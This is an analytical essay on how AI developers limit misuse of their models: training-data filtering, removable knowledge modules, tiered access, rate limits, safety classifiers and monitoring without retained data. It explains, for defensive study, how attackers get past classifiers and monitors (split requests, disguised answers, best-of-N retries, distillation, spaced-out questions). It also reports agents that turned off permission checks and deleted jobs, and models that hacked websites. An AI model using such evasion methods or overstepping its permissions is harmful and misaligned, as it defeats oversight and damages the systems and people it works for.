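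The need for skill is another barrier to removing built-in protections, though it may be weakening. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, and that reversing it has historically taken time and skill. An AI agent that can set up and debug a training run could supply some of that skill.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude, encouragingly, that restricting access to a small amount of especially dangerous data could protect models that aren't trained on it, as long as the data isn't already public. Removing data on some families of viruses mostly affected performance on those families, and the models didn't make up for the gap with what they had learned about others.

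### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss too, but Casper and colleagues report that an OpenAI study found the filtering ineffective. This appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. It's hard to tell why the results differ, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about what it did. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the leading developers who mention filtering say exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

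One possible explanation is how broadly the data were filtered. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of all documents and accepted that many of them were harmless. A company that wants its model to be good at biology has a strong reason to filter more narrowly. Casper and colleagues think the evidence suggests that filtering works when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic. A model that has learned the rest of virology may be able to work out much of what is missing, or relearn it quickly.

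Leaks are another problem, because no filter catches everything and a larger model may learn more from each document that slips through. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a different training method that gives some idea of how much leaks matter. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, so that a filter missed about half of the risky text, the filtered model predicted text on the risky subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training.

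The models were also very different. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights, and OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to reason at length and use tools. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, had no training as assistants, and got only about half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right even without filtering. I would read the evidence differently if OpenAI had trained an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

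 Only a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same large model could separate these explanations.

### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want a model that knows virology, so a developer who wants to serve both the laboratory and the public has to train two models. Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, propose a way to get both from one training run. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this work as an example of methods that may make open-weight models safer.

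The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a few small modules to each layer of a language model, one per risky subject. The enlarged part of each layer outputs m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … , where h is the input, E₁ is the general-purpose core, and E₂ onwards are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. When the text is general, the core always learns, and the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works equally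 well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of what the model knows about virology.

Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module, since anyone who received it could switch it on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved customers.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights. They trained the models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language). Deleting the module for a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the model's general performance stayed close to normal. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 combinations of knowledge.

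GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the data unlabelled, the GRAM model without its modules predicted text on the risky subjects only as well as a normal model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as a normal model 85% of the way through. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to also absorb much of the unlabelled virology text. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this tolerance of missing labels may be the method's most useful property.

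There is less evidence on tampering. After fine-tuning on the missing subjects, the GRAM models recovered about as little as models trained on filtered data, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover more. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

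### Why biology is easier to separate than cybersecurity

All these methods require a developer to decide which knowledge is dangerous and separate it from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

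Specialised biology fits the first description fairly well. A model can explain photosynthesis or write a spreadsheet formula without information about how a particular virus became more transmissible. In the protein experiments, the broadest filter removed about 5% of the entries, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. The separation isn't perfect, because vaccine research draws on some of the same knowledge as weapons research, but most users would never notice the loss.

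In cybersecurity, the overlap is much larger. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, and a security team often has to write a working exploit to show that the flaw is real. Much of hacking skill also comes from general programming, so a developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still have a model that reads code closely, spots mistakes and tests its ideas. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things people pay for. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the open questions for filtering.

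The GRAM results don't settle the matter, even though cybersecurity was one of the four subjects. The researchers took their cybersecurity text from scientific papers and measured how well the model could predict more of it. A model that is bad at predicting such papers may still be able to find a flaw in a program.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

Most of the experiments on filtering and modular training used models with fewer than 7 billion weights, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Within that range, the methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, their filtered model performed on medicine as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power, and the effect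 was smaller in smaller models. Roland and colleagues also found that removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In the protein models, reversing the filter took more resources as size increased.

These trends may not hold for models many times larger. Casper and colleagues point out that models can infer general knowledge from scattered hints, and that nobody knows how much a very large model could reconstruct from text that passes every filter. Filters also have to handle dozens of languages, and images as well as text. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models itself, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that curating data to reduce dangerous abilities is an active research question, not an established solution.

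The encouraging results also come only from comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that in absolute terms the bigger filtered models were still better at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A very large filtered model might therefore be better at virology than a small unfiltered one, and the absolute level is what matters to someone looking for help with a weapon.

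## Which protections exist only while a provider runs the model?

A provider can apply different protections to the same weights for different customers, which a developer cannot do once anyone can download the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that keep it from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. For Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as stronger at cybersecurity than any other model. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to get round the safeguards.

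The extra protections on a hosted model all come from software and staff outside the model. The provider first checks who is sending a request, then limits how much they may ask, then runs classifiers on the request. An employee may later review the account, and the provider can change or withdraw the model.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Exploit code for a security team looks the same as exploit code for a criminal, so a classifier that sees only the text can't tell which of them should have it. Identity checks give the provider something else to go on. It can ask for a name, an employer and a reason, and then relax particular safeguards for the people it approves. Anthropic described three arrangements at the launch:

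| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |
| Fable 5, biology programme (planned) | Selected life-science researchers | On | Off |
| Mythos 5 | Approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Off | On |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a later version of the model, reports that by November 2026 security teams and life scientists could apply through verification programmes.

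These checks fail if the wrong person gets approved access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and led to Mythos Preview, the restricted forerunner of Mythos 5, for about two of them. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out, but only found out because an outsider tipped it off.

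A provider may also never have collected the user information it needs to enforce a restriction. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and suspended both models for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

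Tiered access is also pointless if people can get an equally capable model without it. In the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger complains that Mythos 5 is still invitation-only while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is free to all. The blogger gives no test results to support this comparison. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the leading American ones, so restricting Mythos 5 probably still keeps some capabilities from criminals.

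### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer may use per minute, day or week. The provider's servers keep a count for each account and reject anything over the cap. Companies have commercial reasons to set these limits. For example, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it let subscribers on several plans use up to half their weekly limit on the model for a few days and then charged extra, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

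Rate limits protect against misuse that takes many requests, such as an automated search for a way past the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people made about 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's classifiers and found one serious weakness. If a provider allowed 500 requests a day per account, that many attempts would take 396 days on one account but only about ten days on 40. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the provider can tell when many accounts belong to one person.

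A limit on requests does much less to prevent misuse that takes only a few. One good answer about a weapon could be enough, and no practical limit prevents a customer from asking one question.

Distillation means training a second model on the answers of the first. The provider's protections can apply while someone collects those answers, but the copy's owner could release it without any of them. According to the commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copy noticeably better at agentic tasks in high-risk areas such as coding, hacking and biology. One account could collect 10,000 transcripts in 20 days at 500 a day, a rate that many honest businesses exceed.

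Anthropic therefore also makes the transcripts less useful to copy by showing users summaries of the model's reasoning. For Fable 5, a small model also paraphrases the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the main model writes between uses of software tools. To test this, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on real transcripts. These models clearly improved less at coding and hacking than they would have otherwise, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to bypass them.

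### How a classifier decides

A safety classifier reads the request, the answer or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. It is separate from the model, so an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals still has to get past the classifier. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made this point in defence of Fable 5.

The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block, for instance on chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to write many example conversations of both kinds, and the developer trains the classifier to tell them apart. The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (misuse that gets through) but increases false positives (harmless requests that get blocked). Cunningham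 and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifier would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat.

Their earlier system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so it looked harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which keeps checking the answer in the context of the request as the model writes. This was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

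To cut the cost, they added a cheap first stage, a linear probe, which uses numbers the main model has already computed. At each token t it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here a is the list of the model's activations at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and p is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful. The researchers estimate that computing p for a medium-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

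The probe has to score a conversation before it ends, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. If a harmful conversation opens with "Good morning", ordinary training would teach the probe to score greetings as harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

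In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score (before σ) plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it. They recorded a serious weakness when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

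| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first published version of these classifiers, from 2025, added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of live requests. If the system in the first row still added about 23%, the newest system would add less than 1%. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which Anthropic ran it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

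The evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to beat is weaker, because the counts are small. If it were as easy to beat as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, and the difference could easily be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty rules changed.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions in the form that two known attacks required, it got 49% right with one and 32.3% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because such a wide difference between two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

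### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests probably make up much less than 0.05% of all requests, so even a refusal rate of 0.05% can consist mostly of false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Its classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. (All of these numbers are invented except the 0.05%.) Each day, the classifier correctly flags 95 exchanges, wrongly flags about 5,000, and misses five dangerous ones.

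In general, if m is the share of exchanges that are misuse, r the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged exchange really is misuse is

r × m / (r × m + f × (1 − m)).

With m = 0.00001, r = 0.95 and f = 0.0005, only 1.9% of alarms (about one in 54) are real, even though the classifier judges more than 99.9% of exchanges correctly.

Suppose the provider raises the threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.005% but lowers the share of misuse caught to 70%. There are now 500 false alarms a day, and 12% of all alarms are real, but the classifier misses 30 dangerous exchanges instead of five.

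How a provider can reasonably respond to an alarm depends on these proportions. It can justify withholding one answer even when most alarms are false, because an honest user loses little. But closing accounts after a single alarm would punish more than 50 honest users for every dangerous one.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5 handles false alarms with less disruption to users. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A student whose question about cell division is wrongly flagged still gets a decent answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

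Falling back to an older model lowers the threshold at which a provider should intervene. Let H be the harm from answering a dangerous request and C the loss to an honest user when an answer is withheld. A provider that weighs the two should intervene when the probability of misuse is above C/(C + H). If C is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1%. If the older model's answer is worth 80% as much to the honest user, C falls to 0.2 and the threshold to about 0.2%. A provider with a good fallback can therefore use much more cautious classifiers than one that can only refuse.

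Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most requests about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier classifiers' 0.05%, because those classifiers covered fewer subjects and the researchers measured their rate per request. If each request has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

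Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update meant mainly to help people with everyday questions about health or lab results. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Fallback to an older model fails if that model can also do the dangerous task. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model when Fable 5 came out, so a misuser may still get partial help from it. For Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. Most Claude apps switch models automatically, while businesses that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

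When a provider tells users about a fallback, an attacker can keep adjusting a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic at first kept some other safeguards on Fable 5 invisible, then apologised within days and made them visible. In the statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust". Invisible safeguards can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, but customers can't tell when they are getting worse answers than they paid for.

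In early tests of Fable 5's classifiers, an outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both alone and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most of the dangerous requests in a field, so once one person finds it, many others can reuse it.

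A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is only limited evidence that none exists. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. Nobody in the bounty for the two-stage classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside it found several, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect the attempt before anyone uses the result at scale.

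### Account review and bans

That plan depends on someone noticing the attempt, usually by reviewing stored records of what a customer has asked over days or weeks. Several flags are stronger evidence of misuse than one. If each harmless request has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, only about one honest customer in 50,000 would get three or more flags in 100 requests by chance. But in practice, false alarms aren't random. A toxicologist might set off the classifier every working day, so somebody has to look at what the customer was actually asking before closing the account.

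In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, and some who were wrongly banned may have gone elsewhere. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches of its terms other than dangerous use, such as using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so the total isn't a count of dangerous people.

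A ban can't take back answers the model has already given, and it applies to an account, so a determined person can open another one or borrow a colleague's. Bans work best against misuse that takes a long time and depends on a model the person can't get elsewhere.

### Protections that were switched off

In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with hosted classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, and the company did not realise it. Anthropic pays outside firms to supply the people who chat with its models and rate the answers on these platforms.

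Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the models and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing reached the staff whose job was to look for misuse, and staff in that position can't distinguish this kind of failure from an absence of misuse.

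Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could check them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message sent in the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks picked at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

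That is fairly good evidence that the gap did no serious harm, though Sonnet 5, like any classifier, can miss things. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were too short to help anyone much with a weapon. But it now thinks its own systems are more likely to have other gaps of this kind. Its previous risk report, from February, did not consider the human-feedback platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

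Anthropic's internal monitoring also had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered any of this, and Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

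Even where monitors run, they may cover only a sample of traffic. Anthropic's monitor examined 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, and the cybersecurity incidents that worried the company most all happened in that category. If a monitor picks one call in 500 at random, an agent has to make about 350 calls before there is an even chance that the monitor examines at least one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a related case in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic didn't notice until a later review, which it started because of events at OpenAI.

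Hosted protections still have value. Anthropic could find the contractor gap, close it and search the old conversations, which nobody could do for 133 million exchanges on private laptops. But customers and governments can't assume that a protection is working just because the provider has announced it.

### Patching and recall

As a last resort, a provider can change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users didn't have to install anything, and they couldn't keep the faulty version.

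The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a harder test, because it involved Anthropic's two most capable models and every customer who used them. After the order of June 12, the company updated its safeguards and negotiated with the government. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day, less than three weeks after the order (see also Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

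The recall cut off everyone, including honest users such as organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software. Recall also only affects future requests. Exploit code that Fable 5 wrote on June 11 still worked on June 13, and a model that somebody had trained on Fable 5's answers would have kept running.

Recall works only if no copy of the weights has left the provider's control. A thief who copied Mythos 5 would have a model with no classifiers, no account and no rate limit. Anthropic's precautions include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and only 1 megabyte a second can get out, copying them takes more than eleven days, which gives staff time to notice. These precautions are meant to stop criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic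 acknowledges that they aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and says that no leading developer has reached that standard. It also expects theft to become more tempting as providers close off other ways to access a model without safeguards.

An order like the one of June 12 could not have taken the open-weight gpt-oss offline, because there is no central service to suspend. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to find serious faults before release. Casper and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which the developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only after it has had a chance to change its plans.

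## What can a provider detect if it keeps no customer data?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still screen traffic live but cannot store it for later review. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out rules for its most capable models, states that the company's usage policy and enforcement systems also apply to customers with ZDR.

OpenAI makes a narrow exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material. It keeps these images and has staff review them because US law requires it to report such material.

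ZDR makes less difference within a single conversation. A model doesn't store earlier messages, so chat software usually sends the whole conversation again with each new message, and a classifier can check all of it. When the user opens a new conversation or switches accounts, the provider can't connect the new messages to the earlier ones.

### Harmless questions that add up

Suppose one customer in 100,000 is planning to steal a painting from a museum. Over a few weeks, and in separate conversations, this person asks a model what alarms museums use, when night guards change shifts, how to cut laminated glass, and how people sell paintings that have no papers. Plenty of honest people ask questions like these. Say the thief is 20 times as likely as an honest customer to ask any one of them. (All of these numbers are invented.) If honest customers' questions are independent of one another,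 the odds that someone who has asked n of the questions is the thief are about

20ⁿ / 100,000.

The chance that the customer is malicious is about 1 in 5,000 after one question, 1 in 250 after two, 7% after three and 62% after all four. If a classifier sees only one question at a time, its estimate never rises above 1 in 5,000. If a provider blocked customers on that basis, almost everyone it blocked would be honest.

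Honest customers' questions aren't independent, though. If ten customers in every 100,000 are security consultants or crime novelists who ask all four questions, they outnumber the thief ten to one. A provider that stores records can detect the sequence, but someone still has to find out who the customer is and why they are asking.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives a similar example from hacking. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or about which security tools can detect it.

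Repetition can be a warning sign too. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work. Each variation alone looks like an odd request, so a provider can recognize the attack only by looking at many of them together.

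A provider could keep short notes instead of full conversations, such as a tally of how often the classifier has flagged each account. But the museum thief never triggers a flag, so the tally stays at zero. To catch the thief this way, the provider would also have to note the subjects of harmless questions, and those notes would reveal a lot about the customer. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

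### From a 30-day rule to records that customers hold

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it required that all prompts and answers be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic already kept consumers' chats, so the rule changed nothing for consumers. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept retention or stay with older models.

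Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said the company kept data because classifiers can detect espionage or data extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this, with software that prevented copying and a log they couldn't alter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but never explained why it chose 30 days.

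Many business customers accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections. A firm that lets another company hold its sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms also work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow an Anthropic reviewer to see them.

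Customers of AWS's Bedrock service also objected to their data leaving AWS. A forum post by TomAnthony, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, quoted AWS's warning that, once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS’s data and security boundary". InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data within AWS. However, under its current terms, AWS keeps the records itself.

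In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests, but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR with its most capable models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and added the example of an agent that continues after the user tells it to stop. But it argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the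 preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it said it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. The retreat was partial, because Anthropic still held that detection needs stored records, though it no longer insisted that it or a cloud company keep them. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

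Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR. In November it still listed this option and had extended it to the new Fable 5.2, generally for an organisation's own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw the option, for instance in response to misuse. For some customers, Anthropic has therefore been running its most capable public models without the checks across requests that it called essential in August. Anthropic chose these customers, which lowers the risk, but their credentials can still be stolen.

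### How the two designs work

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.2 under EFS. When an employee sends a request, the live classifiers check it as usual. The prompt and answer then go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

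An automated system reads a rolling window of these records, looking for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do. No one at Anthropic reads the conversations. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer may choose only some of them.

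OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, except that OpenAI also receives an alert. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
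| Where the records are | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the automated system reads | Prompts and answers in a rolling window | Prompts and answers from related interactions |
| Who gets the alert | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |

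In both designs, software must read the conversations to compare them. The customer's keys prevent the provider's staff from reading the records, but the monitoring system must still be able to decrypt them. The customer therefore must trust that the system sends out only what the provider describes. OpenAI has said that its system discards the data after analysis and keeps only narrow signals about any abuse it finds.

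Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September that might have helped outsiders check the design, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

### When the customer has to investigate itself

Both companies leave the detailed investigation to the customer, who may be the one misusing the model.

Anthropic answers that large organisations have long watched for misconduct by their own staff and now want help to do the same for AI agents. It also reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Those customers are victims and have a strong reason to investigate. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept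 stolen credentials from one session to the next.

An employer may also be better than the provider at telling legitimate requests from malicious ones. If a bank employee asks for exploit code on several days in a row, the bank can find out in minutes whether that person's job is to test its defences, while an Anthropic reviewer might never find out. In the museum example, an employer could quickly tell the security consultant from the thief.

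This reasoning fails if the customer is a front for the attackers. The attackers would receive the alert about their own attack, ignore it, and learn which behaviour to avoid next time. The main protection is that both systems are open only to eligible customers, and a hacking gang would struggle to use a supervised bank as a front. Neither announcement specifies the eligibility criteria, so it's hard to judge how easily a small, new firm could qualify.

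Honest customers can also have reasons not to investigate misuse. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's database, a thorough investigation might expose the company to a lawsuit. A software firm that builds an app on Claude or GPT may not want to discover that its best-paying user is a fraudster. Others may lack the staff to review alerts, which Help Net Security notes is now the customer's job.

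OpenAI's design deals better with a customer that does nothing about an alert, because OpenAI sees the alert's category and severity and can cut the customer off. But it has to decide whether to do so without seeing the conversations. If it closed the account of everyone who asked all four museum questions, it would cut off ten consultants and novelists for every thief. It could ask for the conversations first, but the customer decides which ones to share.

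EFS sends its flags to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. The company can still act on what its live classifiers find, but it seems to depend on the customer to respond to patterns that show up only across many requests.

An attacker might also evade the monitoring by spacing out their questions. Anthropic hasn't said how long its rolling window is. If it were 30 days and the museum thief waited 20 days between questions, no window would contain more than two questions, and the estimated chance of a theft would never rise above 1 in 250. The June rule had the same limitation, because Anthropic normally deleted records after 30 days.

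Separate storage may make it harder to detect attacks that involve several customers. If a criminal stole API keys from ten companies and did a tenth of the work with each, a provider that held all the records could compare them. Under EFS, each company can investigate only its own tenth, unless the automated system compares records across companies. Anthropic says detection requires comparing activity across accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether EFS does this across customers.

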